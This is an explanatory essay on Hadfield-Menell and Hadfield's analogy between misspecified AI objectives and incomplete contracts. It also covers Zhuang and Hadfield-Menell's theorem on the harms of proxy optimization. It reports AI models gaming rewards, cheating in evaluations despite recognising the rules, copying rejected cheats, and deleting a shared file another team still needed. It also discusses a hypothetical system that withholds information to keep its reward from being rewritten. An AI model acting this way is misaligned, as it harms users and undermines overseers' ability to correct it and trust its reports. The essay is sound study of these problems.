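# Misspecified objectives and incomplete contracts: the work of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

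## Why compare an AI system's objective with an incomplete contract?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial systems pursue the goals of the people who build them, use them or live alongside them. A standard case comes from the AI company OpenAI, whose *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a software agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it, and the company's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

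The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. In CoastRunners the reward function counted targets, but the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race. A stated objective that differs in this way from what the people concerned value is called a misspecified objective. Hadfield-Menell (2021) distinguishes this failure from ordinary malfunction in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. If a self-driving car crashes because its vision software performs badly, better software helps. But a recommender system that spreads polarising or addictive content by maximising engagement is already doing well at the goal its designers stated, and a more capable system will be better at exploiting the gap between that goal and what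 people value.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on misspecified objectives as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He developed the comparison with contracts with his mother, Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar then at the University of Southern California. She presented the idea in a talk titled "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" at a 2017 workshop on aligned AI. Their full paper, with the same title, appeared as a preprint in April 2018, and a 2019 paper condensed it for a conference on AI, ethics and society. In 2020 Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang followed it with "Consequences of Misaligned AI", which presents a formal model of objectives that leave out things people care about.

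The comparison builds on three earlier papers from the Berkeley group. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot uncertain about its objective has reason to let a human switch it off, provided the human is not too irrational. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

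### The principal-agent problem

Economists had encountered the same problem with people. A principal, such as an employer, wants something done and gives the work to an agent, such as an employee, who responds to whatever is rewarded. The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in the title of a 1975 article, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". For example, universities hope for learning but reward grades, and some students organise to cheat.

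In theory, the perfect remedy is what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that states what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. A court might enforce it by awarding damages, or the people around the two parties might enforce it by shunning whoever breaks it. Under such a contract, the agent never gains by doing something the principal would not want. The AI counterpart is a reward function that assigns the right value to every action in every state of the world.

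Real agreements fall short of this even when they look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The contract appears to cover every outcome, since the buyer pays if the peas arrive and the supplier is in breach if they do not. But if a hurricane destroys the crop, the contract, read literally, still obliges the supplier to deliver, which neither party intended. If the peas arrive on time but rotten, the buyer still owes $200. The parties could add clauses about storms and quality, but the contract would still not cover a closed road or a strike at the warehouse. An agreement that leaves some circumstances or actions uncovered is an incomplete contract. OpenAI's reward function had the same fault, since it gave sensible values for a boat on an ordinary lap but not for one in the lagoon.

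The comparison has a limit, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already pointed out. Human agents have desires of their own, so an employee may shirk even under a perfectly clear contract. An artificial agent has no desire for leisure, and its designers could simply install the correct reward function if they could write it down. Misalignment arises because the principal has information about the goal that the agent lacks. It therefore resembles the problem of a contract that omits necessary terms more than the problem of a lazy employee.

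### Six reasons for incompleteness

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list six reasons that economists and lawyers give for incomplete contracts and pair each with a counterpart in AI.

People who draft contracts cannot think of everything, a limit economists call bounded rationality. People who write reward functions have the same limit. In *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, using dirt paths where possible and staying off the grass. She does not consider that it might meet lava. When it does, its terrain classifier returns a meaningless label, the label produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot drives in. A gap in a contract gives the parties a reason to stop and ask, but a reward function returns a number for everything, including lava, so nothing shows which situations the designer failed to foresee. Amodei, Olah and colleagues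 (2016) similarly note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others.

Other gaps remain because filling them would take too much money or work. A clause about a remote event may cost more to draft than it is worth, and an engineer can likewise decide that one more situation does not justify the design work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) mentions a self-driving car whose designers worked out its reward function for clear weather. To cover other conditions as well, they would have to find a single function that works in all of them. The paper suggests designing a reward for each environment separately and letting an algorithm combine them, which lightened the designers' work and improved performance. The analogy with contracts is close, and it implies that these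 gaps shrink as design becomes easier or as higher stakes justify more work.

Some contract terms would be useless even if the drafter had perfect foresight and unlimited time. A clause requiring an employee's best effort achieves little if nobody can observe effort, or if the employer can observe it but cannot prove it to a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such terms to rewards that engineers cannot implement because no known technique solves the learning problem. Recommender systems are an example. Their operators might well prefer to promote good content, but, as Hadfield-Menell notes in his dissertation, designers do not yet have clear techniques for defining "good" engagement, so the systems optimize for interactions that are easy to count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that all three reasons for incomplete contracts carry over reasonably well to AI. Unverifiable effort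 and unsolved learning problems may differ in how long they last, though. Effort stays hidden from a court because of who holds the information, whereas new research can solve a learning problem. Their paper lists methods that make some progress, such as inferring a reward function from demonstrations or predicting it from human feedback.

Contracts can also be incomplete on purpose. A buyer and a supplier who expect to know more in a year's time may fix terms for that year and leave the rest to a new negotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a natural counterpart in AI: a designer can work out a fuller reward function now, or release the system and settle the remaining questions as information comes in. Their example is "safe exploration", the problem of keeping a learning system from disastrous experiments. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot that ought to try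 out ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The example is an imperfect fit, because Amodei and colleagues list safe exploration among the problems that can remain when the designer has specified the correct objective, so revising the reward function would not by itself keep the mop out of the outlet. It does still raise the question of how much harm an early release might do before the revision arrives.

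The parties may also leave a gap for somebody else to fill, typically a court that will know more when a dispute comes up. This is the thinnest of the six pairs, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield name completion by a third party as a reason for misspecified rewards but give no separate AI example of it. The office cleaning robot can serve as one. It should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, and it can check by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything. Their answers complete a reward function they did not write. AI systems in general have no equivalent of a court, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether anyone should build one. They put more hope in machines that learn to read the implied terms that law and custom add to human contracts.

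The last pair concerns strategy, where the authors say that the accounts "do not translate as obviously". A party who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet, because raising it would give away valuable information. Designers and machines do not bargain over a reward function in that way. The authors offer two substitutes. One is adversarial blinding, in which a designer hides information from a learning system to improve its behaviour. For example, a network trained on simulated images may cope better with real ones if it cannot distinguish the two. This is deliberate incompleteness, but the designer withholds information about the data, which differs from leaving a term out of a contract. The other substitute is reward preservation, in which a system that predicts that people will rewrite its reward function might withhold information from them to keep its current one. This is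 much closer to the contracting party's silence, though in 2018 the authors expected it only of systems more advanced than those of the day.

### Routine, and perhaps unavoidable

From these parallels Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The strength of the claim varies. In their May 2018 slides, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, they drop "largely" and call it "unavoidable and pervasive". In a later profile, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Hadfield-Menell says it is "unlikely, if not impossible" that people can give an AI system a complete specification of what they value. How often misspecification happens is a separate question from whether anyone could prevent it, and the evidence on the two differs in quality.

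Some observed cases support the word "routine", including the boat race and commercial recommender systems. Many of the other familiar examples, including the lava and the wet mop, are thought experiments. Researchers also reuse a few favourite examples, and *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) still opened with the boat. The 2018 paper does not count how often designers get a reward function right, and OpenAI remarked in its account of the race that imperfect proxies often work well. It seems safe to say that stated objectives ordinarily differ from intended ones, but it is much less clear how often the difference does damage.

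Fewer of the six reasons for misspecification support calling it "unavoidable" than the paper's summary suggests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe planned renegotiation and completion by a third party as settings where a complete contract is feasible but not optimal, so a designer who leaves a gap for those reasons could have closed it. Adversarial blinding is also a choice. Specifying rewards can become easier, and some rewards that are impossible to implement "given the state of the art" may become possible as the technology improves. That leaves bounded rationality as the main support for the claim.

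In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, Patel (2025) raised the objection that the boat race looks like just a badly designed reward. Hadfield agreed that designers could fix that one by rewarding a win, "but you can't do that with everything". She recalled that economists used to say the answer to a bad contract was a better one, until they accepted that nobody can write a perfect contract. She also granted that the market corrects narrow products, since no customer will buy a racing agent that does not win races. She worries about general-purpose systems whose actions affect people other than the buyer. The argument from limited foresight is most convincing for these systems, because the range of situations has no obvious end.

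A later mathematical result supports a related claim, that even a slight misspecification can matter in principle. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) defines two reward functions as "unhackable" if a gain on one can never bring a loss on the other. Suppose an agent may follow any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, including rules that choose at random with any probabilities. Then two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite list of random ones. The theorem does not show that designers must misspecify the reward, or that training will find the policies on which the two functions diverge.

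Even if the machine is uncertain about its objective, somebody still has to specify a prior, an initial spread of probability over possible reward functions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning replaces the choice of a reward function with the choice of this prior.

If some divergence will remain, designers need to work out which incomplete reward function serves people best. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to treat this as a central task, much as economists turned to designing the best incomplete contract once they had given up on the complete one. The best function is not necessarily the one closest to the true goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss 2010 work on reward design in *Inverse Reward Design*, which found that an agent of limited ability may do better with a reward function that differs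 from its designer's real objective. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also starts from principal-agent economics and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

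## What can the economics and law of contracts teach AI designers?

Contract theory deals with people, who, unlike machines, have interests of their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it is still relevant to AI design, because a conflict of interest can arise when a machine is trained with a reward function other than the one its designers meant. Actions that benefit one side may then harm the other, as circling the lagoon did in the boat race. Economists call this situation strategic, even if the machine has no hidden plan.

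Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its stated reward function diverges from what people value, so that it may score well in ways that harm them. Much ordinary software fits this definition. A "strongly strategic" system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to achieve its original goal. In 2018 they did not know how, or whether, such systems would develop.

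### Selling the firm to the agent

When a contract does not cover a decision about an asset, the asset's owner makes it. Early work on incomplete contracts by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore found that joint profit is highest when an asset belongs to the party whose uncontracted decisions affect that profit more. If that party is the agent, the best solution may be to sell the agent the firm. For example, a taxi driver on a wage has little reason to spare the clutch, but a driver who has bought the taxi keeps the fares and pays for the repairs, so no contract needs to specify how to treat the clutch.

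Designers can reward a machine as if it owned the asset, so that its reward depends on everything the asset earns or loses and not on one task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could reward it for accurate tags alone, or also for the size of the network, advertising revenue and success in recruiting and keeping employees, with penalties for bad publicity. Google's software had tagged black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all these measures because it offended widely shared values. A system with an owner's reward would have had an incentive to avoid that error even if nobody had listed it in advance.

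The proposal's obvious weakness is that a company's returns reflect only the harms that affect the company. An error that injures a few people without publicity may leave revenue unchanged, and advertising revenue can reward the addictive content that designers want to avoid. Returns also arrive late and have many causes, so they give a learning system little information about any single tag. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate a full sale with giving the machine the true human utility function, which they acknowledge is already the central difficulty of alignment. In practice, ownership gives the machine a broader proxy for that function.

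### Measured and unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore be better than a bonus. In an example from George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, a garage that pays mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need.

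Suppose an agent divides ten hours between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, q, and the principal receives √(m × q). If the agent cares only about a bonus on m, it spends all ten hours on measured work and the principal receives √(10 × 0) = 0. An even split would yield √(5 × 5) = 5. Now suppose the agent also values each unit of the principal's result as much as one unit of bonus. Without a bonus, it splits its time evenly. A bonus of 0.75 per measured hour moves it to eight hours of measured work and two of unmeasured work, which lowers the principal's result to √(8 × 2) = 4.

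The advice to drop the bonus holds only if the agent does useful work without it. Many teachers care about teaching, but an agent that works only for the bonus would do nothing on a fixed salary, and the principal would again receive 0. The same is true of a system that learns only from its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not state this condition, though their driving example satisfies it. Engineers can reward a car reliably for speed but only unreliably for accommodating other drivers, so they may need to weaken the reward for speed for the reward for cooperation to have an effect. The lesson for designers is therefore to weaken or drop a precise reward when something else guides the system on the rest of the job, such as a noisy reward or earlier training on human behaviour.

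The authors' suggestions for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on control rights distinguishes the right to intervene from the information needed to do so, which implies that a system's beliefs about what its overseers know could affect how much it learns and shares. Following Michael Spence's theory of costly signalling, designers might treat a system's willingness to seek human input as a sign of alignment, because a misaligned system loses more by being corrected. But such a system could ask only where the answer hardly matters. When a contract is renegotiated, the old one sets the terms on which a person will accept the new one, so designers should consider how a system's first reward function might make it resist a second.

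### Implied terms and the vase

The paper's main claim comes from law. Legal scholars had long urged economists to notice that courts and customs fill the gaps in contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield urge AI researchers to do the same. They take an example from Amodei and colleagues in which a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, but finds a vase of water in its path when it starts work. If the robot earns one point per box, and going round the vase means moving two fewer boxes over a shift, it earns two more points by knocking the vase over.

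A person paid a dollar for each box she carries, under a contract that does not mention vases, would walk around the vase even though the detour loses her two dollars. The text of her contract matches the robot's reward function, so it does not explain why she avoids the vase. She does so because the contract also has implied terms, which are obligations added by law or custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. If she expects all this to cost her fifty dollars, she is better off giving up the two dollars.

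Implied terms come from the community's normative structure, meaning the laws, customs and sanctions by which it classes actions as acceptable or wrongful. Both parties know about this structure when they make the agreement, so the principal can forget to mention vases without much risk, and the carrier can trust that nobody will expect her to finish the job if the principal locks her out. The robot's designers can't foresee every obstacle either, but the robot has no implied terms to fall back on. It would need to predict which actions the community would judge wrongful and subtract points for them, in this example more than two. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need such "normative resources external to the reward structure".

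The example is better evidence that these resources are useful than that they are necessary. A robot that stopped to ask its owner about every unfamiliar object would also avoid breaking the vase, though it would interrupt the owner often. That method would work poorly when the owner is absent or the vase belongs to somebody else.

Designers might instead try to build the community's norms directly into an AI system. The authors consider this as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary between communities and depend heavily on context. Developers have since encountered the same limit. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution for its AI models contrasts judgment with clear rules, which "fail to anticipate every situation".

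The authors vary the case to show where a general instruction to minimise impact on the environment fails. The carrier may have a deadline that she can meet only by knocking over the vase. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, while nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A penalty on impact alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the physical impact on the vase is the same in each. A person can tell them apart by asking what people around her would condemn.

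### Norms, preferences and silly rules

Learning norms also differs from learning preferences, the more common aim in AI research. A preference belongs to an individual, whereas a norm is a durable pattern in how a group behaves and responds. Most people in a town might privately dislike its dress code but follow it because they expect others to criticise them if they don't. A machine that surveyed their preferences would predict the wrong conduct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that some preferences result from people working out how their community will react. In the abstract of a later talk, *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argues that societies use shared classifications of conduct to align people's behaviour, without needing to give everyone the same preferences.

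In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They describe the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Over nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that watched them and inferred the purpose of an arrow might well leave out the smoke and use feathers of any color. It would then break rules that the Awá take seriously enough to mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

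Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simulation to explain why groups might keep such rules. Each group has 100 members, who stay only while they expect enough of the others to punish violations. An encounter governed by a silly rule puts little at stake but still shows whether a bystander is willing to punish. When silly rules imposed little burden, groups with many of them survived false alarms about enforcement better and broke up faster when enforcement really had declined. When signalling a willingness to punish became more burdensome, these groups collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement. In the 2018 simulation, every member knows all the rules from the start and has to learn only how many others enforce them, so the result helps explain why pointless rules persist but leaves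 open whether a machine can discover them.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this with language models. A newcomer model joined two others in answering exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble"; otherwise they replied "No response." A newcomer that could only look back at earlier debates largely failed to learn the rules. It did much better with an added component that inferred the rule or edited its answers to match the group's.

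Even then, the system could not distinguish rules from habits, and it also copied individual members' quirks that nobody enforced. The researchers next capped answers at 200 words and gave members wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The models did not become more selective, whereas children copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. With the strongest model in the added component, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. The newcomer itself was a small model, and the experiments used only one set of exam questions, so Wynn and colleagues have not shown that a stronger agent would fail the same way.

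Obligations that people ordinarily expect are closer to the vase example. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. A request to delete old documents, for example, implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of 205 scenarios, although it met 72.7 percent of the individual criteria on average. In the partial failures they analysed, the models could have found the missing information but often did not look for it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed, so the 48.3 percent does not estimate everyday performance. The models could not ask the user questions, and newer models have since replaced them.

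### From knowing a norm to following it

A carrier who knows the norm about vases also has a motive to follow it, because sanctions affect her money, reputation and self-respect. A machine has none of these unless its designers supply a substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that external penalties are hard to transfer to machines, so they look to guilt and shame, by which people punish themselves. They cite Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. The machine's equivalent would be a loss for any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

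That loss is part of a reward function, so the original problem remains, though it is smaller. Somebody must decide how large the loss should be, and the prediction of disapproval may be wrong. A system trained hard against a faulty predictor could find actions that people condemn but the predictor fails to flag. The proposal still improves on a list of forbidden acts, since a predictor can cover objects that nobody thought to list.

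Recent tests show that a model can recognise a rule and still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. These actions broke limits set for the task, so a failure to notice an unstated obligation cannot explain them all.

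Disapproval may also have little effect on what models copy from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The agents seem to have learned more from seeing the cheat than from seeing whether it was accepted. But a label is a mild sanction, and these results do not show how agents would respond to a penalty that reduced their own reward.

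AI models vary widely in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security firm Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, which averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that was told to free space in a shared store and deleted a file another team was still using, a case much like the vase.

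Such cheating can be interpreted as the breach of an implied term, though Gray Swan does not present it that way. On that interpretation, the low rates show that some current agents usually keep to unstated limits in these scenarios. The rates don't show whether the agents do so because they predict what people would condemn, as the 2018 proposal requires, or because developers have trained them out of particular tricks.

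### Whose norms?

A machine that learned a community's norms accurately would also learn the unjust ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want it to predict the responses of human normative structure "whatever its content". This suits a world of varied customs, but it gives the machine no reason to refuse to enforce racial segregation where the community punishes those who defy it. Their appeal to Smith suggests a possible answer, since his spectator asks whether conduct deserves blame, and neighbours may punish conduct that does not. But a machine would need a moral standard beyond the record of what people punish to tell deserved blame from actual blame.

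The record can also be biased. LaCroix discusses predictive policing systems that learn from biased arrest data, while the communities they affect most have the least opportunity to correct them. Arrests are sanctions, so a system that learned norms from them would learn the biases of the police as well as the law.

Even an agent with good norms must work out what it owes to whom. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that its agents had a designated owner but also dealt with other people and agents, and had no reliable way to tell these roles apart or rank their obligations. Researchers who write tests face a version of the same problem. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the unstated requirements in their tests reflect their own perspectives and may not represent users of other cultures and ages.

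Several later proposals replace the norms a community happens to enforce with standards that people would accept. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite the 2018 paper among earlier criticisms of the view that AI should satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. This proposal gives a reason to reject an oppressive custom, because the people it oppresses would not agree to it. But the negotiation may be slow, expensive or impossible to hold.

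Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Their ideal is the agreement that the affected parties would reach in a fair bargain. One way they formalise it is to measure each party's gain over what it would have without an agreement, then choose the agreement with the highest product of gains. Gains of 4 and 4 are therefore better than gains of 9 and 1, because their product is 16 rather than 9, even though their sum is smaller. The system usually can't find this agreement exactly, so it chooses a method by weighing the expected benefit against the resources required. A stored rule against breaking things would do for an ordinary vase, while the urgent medical equipment might justify simulating what the owner and the patients would agree to. However, the result depends on what each party starts with. A party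 with little to fall back on may count a poor bargain as a gain, so an unjust distribution can carry over into the agreement.

LaCroix relies more on institutions than on the design of the machine. Developers, users and affected communities will continue to disagree, so institutions have to decide whose objectives count and give the people affected a way to contest the decision. If the carrier's employer charges her for the vase and she thinks the charge is unfair, she can already contest it in court.

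## When does pursuing an incomplete objective make people worse off?

The comparison with contracts explains why stated objectives leave things out, but an omission may do little harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, the principal ends up worse off however the agent pursues the incomplete objective.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. The principal's utility, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A second function, C, represents limited resources. It also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

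The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. It starts from a given state and changes the world continuously, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy objective is as high as possible. The results require no other assumptions about the route, so they don't depend on the optimization method. The model contains no uncertainty, and only the agent changes the world.

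Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy objective that increases with each attribute it includes. If the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy objective and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. The proxy objective would then increase, so the process could not have settled.

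Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Berkeley center, had made the point informally six years earlier. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the model, the omitted attributes always fall to their lowest values, because all the attributes compete for the same resources. Teachers paid according to test scores neglect creative problem-solving for a similar reason.

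Theorem 1 does not prove that the principal ends up worse off. If the minimum values of the omitted attributes are tolerable, the gains on the included attributes may outweigh the losses.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" if it is guaranteed to bring utility down to a chosen level u or lower. More exactly, if the proxy objective converges to its highest feasible value, utility must converge to u or less. If the proxy objective only keeps returning towards that value, utility must keep dropping to u or less.

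Theorem 2 states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous proxy objective that rises in each of its J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly if the floor b_k is below B.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Here, going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or lowers utility below u. Raising one attribute indefinitely requires lowering another indefinitely, and at some point the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

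The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor is low enough, the agent could increase that score by lowering an omitted attribute a little further and raising an included one. The agent will therefore eventually exceed that score, and every feasible state with a higher score is worth less than u.

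The low floor matters as much as compactness. B depends on u, so a larger loss requires a lower floor. With fixed floors, utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. The paper's abstract describes the result as "arbitrarily low overall utility", which is true only if the floor can be as low as necessary.

Compactness is hard to judge directly, so Proposition 1 gives a test based on sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i, (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i), is the value gained by raising the attribute slightly, divided by the resources used to raise it. Compactness is guaranteed if three conditions hold: (1) each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and tends to zero; (2) U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; and (3) a small rise in any attribute always uses resources at no less than some fixed positive rate.

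### An example with two attributes

Suppose U = 2 − exp(−s1) − exp(−s2), and s1 + s2 can be at most 2. The agent's proxy objective is s1 alone, and the world starts at (0, 2). Each unit of either attribute uses one unit of resources, so the sensitivity of each attribute is exp(−s_i), which satisfies Proposition 1. If the agent always uses all the resources, it passes through these states:

| State (s1, s2) | Utility | Sensitivity of s1 | Sensitivity of s2 |
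|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (2, 0) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| (3, −1) | −0.77 | 0.05 | 2.72 |
| (5, −3) | −18.1 | 0.01 | 20.1 |

At the start the principal has plenty of s2 and little s1, so the agent helps by trading s2 for s1. After (1, 1), each further unit of s1 is worth less than the unit of s2 it replaces, and overoptimization begins. By (2, 0) the principal has lost the whole gain. At (5, −3) the agent is still giving up s2, even though a small change in s2 now affects the principal's utility about 3,000 times as much as the same change in s1.

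The outcome depends on the minimum value of s2. If the minimum is 0.5, the process stops at (1.5, 0.5), where utility is 1.17, which is below the best possible 1.26 but above the starting value of 0.86. The principal breaks even if the minimum is 0 and ends up worse off if it is any lower.

If the utility function is instead U = s1 + s2, utility is 2 both at the start and at (5, −3), so the same shift does no harm. Sensitivity is 1 everywhere, so it never declines. Compactness fails because, for example, the feasible states with utility of at least 1 form an unbounded strip.

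Some proxy objectives are unsafe even when compactness fails. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example where U = x + 2y and x + y is at most 5. An agent that maximises y also maximises utility, whatever the lower limits on x and y. But an agent that maximises x pushes y to its lower limit and leaves utility at 5 + y, which falls without bound as that limit is lowered. Without compactness, Theorem 2 implies only that some proxy objective and some route avoid the guaranteed loss.

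### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

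The system does best on that objective by raising both rewarded attributes to √50, about 7.07, and leaving the other two at zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1. The best possible allocation, 5 for each attribute, gives 20. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources evenly to the rewarded attributes would raise utility to 20 and then lower it to 14.1, leaving the site worse off. A site that started below 14.1 would still end up better off.

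The authors say that this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it shows a decline in utility, not an unlimited loss. The model requires C to rise in every attribute, and a sum of squares rises only when the attributes are above zero. Lowering well-being to −3 uses as much of the budget as raising it to 3, so the system gains nothing by lowering well-being below zero, however low the floor. Neth gives a version with a constraint that rises everywhere: 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, utility is x + y, and the agent maximises x. With a floor of 0 under y, utility ends at about 4.25, which is a gain from a start of (2, 2) and a loss from (3, 3). With a floor of −10, it would end at about −5.7, and lower floors would reduce it without limit.

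### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published the referees' reports. One referee complained that the paper relied heavily on its assumptions of strict increase without discussing them enough. The same referee restated Theorem 2 as a near-tautology: going arbitrarily far must reduce utility arbitrarily unless one can go arbitrarily far without reducing it. Another found it obvious that an objective covering only some attributes could leave the user much worse off.

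The complaint about strict increase is partly right. Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires the proxy objective to increase strictly in its own attributes but does not require this of true utility. The assumption about resources is harder to drop. If a healthier community made revenue easier to earn, lowering well-being would not free resources, and the agent might protect well-being to increase revenue. The model therefore applies best where the omitted attributes compete with the included ones for resources.

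Inventing one harmful proxy objective is easy, but Theorem 2 applies to every incomplete proxy of its kind. The proof also shows that the outcome depends on the floor, which Russell's remark does not mention. The referee's paraphrase omits both points, so it does not show that the result is obvious.

A third referee rejected the whole setup, arguing that it assumed an agent able to perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test their objectives before use. The referee also doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences. The first objection has weakened since 2020, because companies now deploy general-purpose agents such as those in Gray Swan's tests, but the second still stands.

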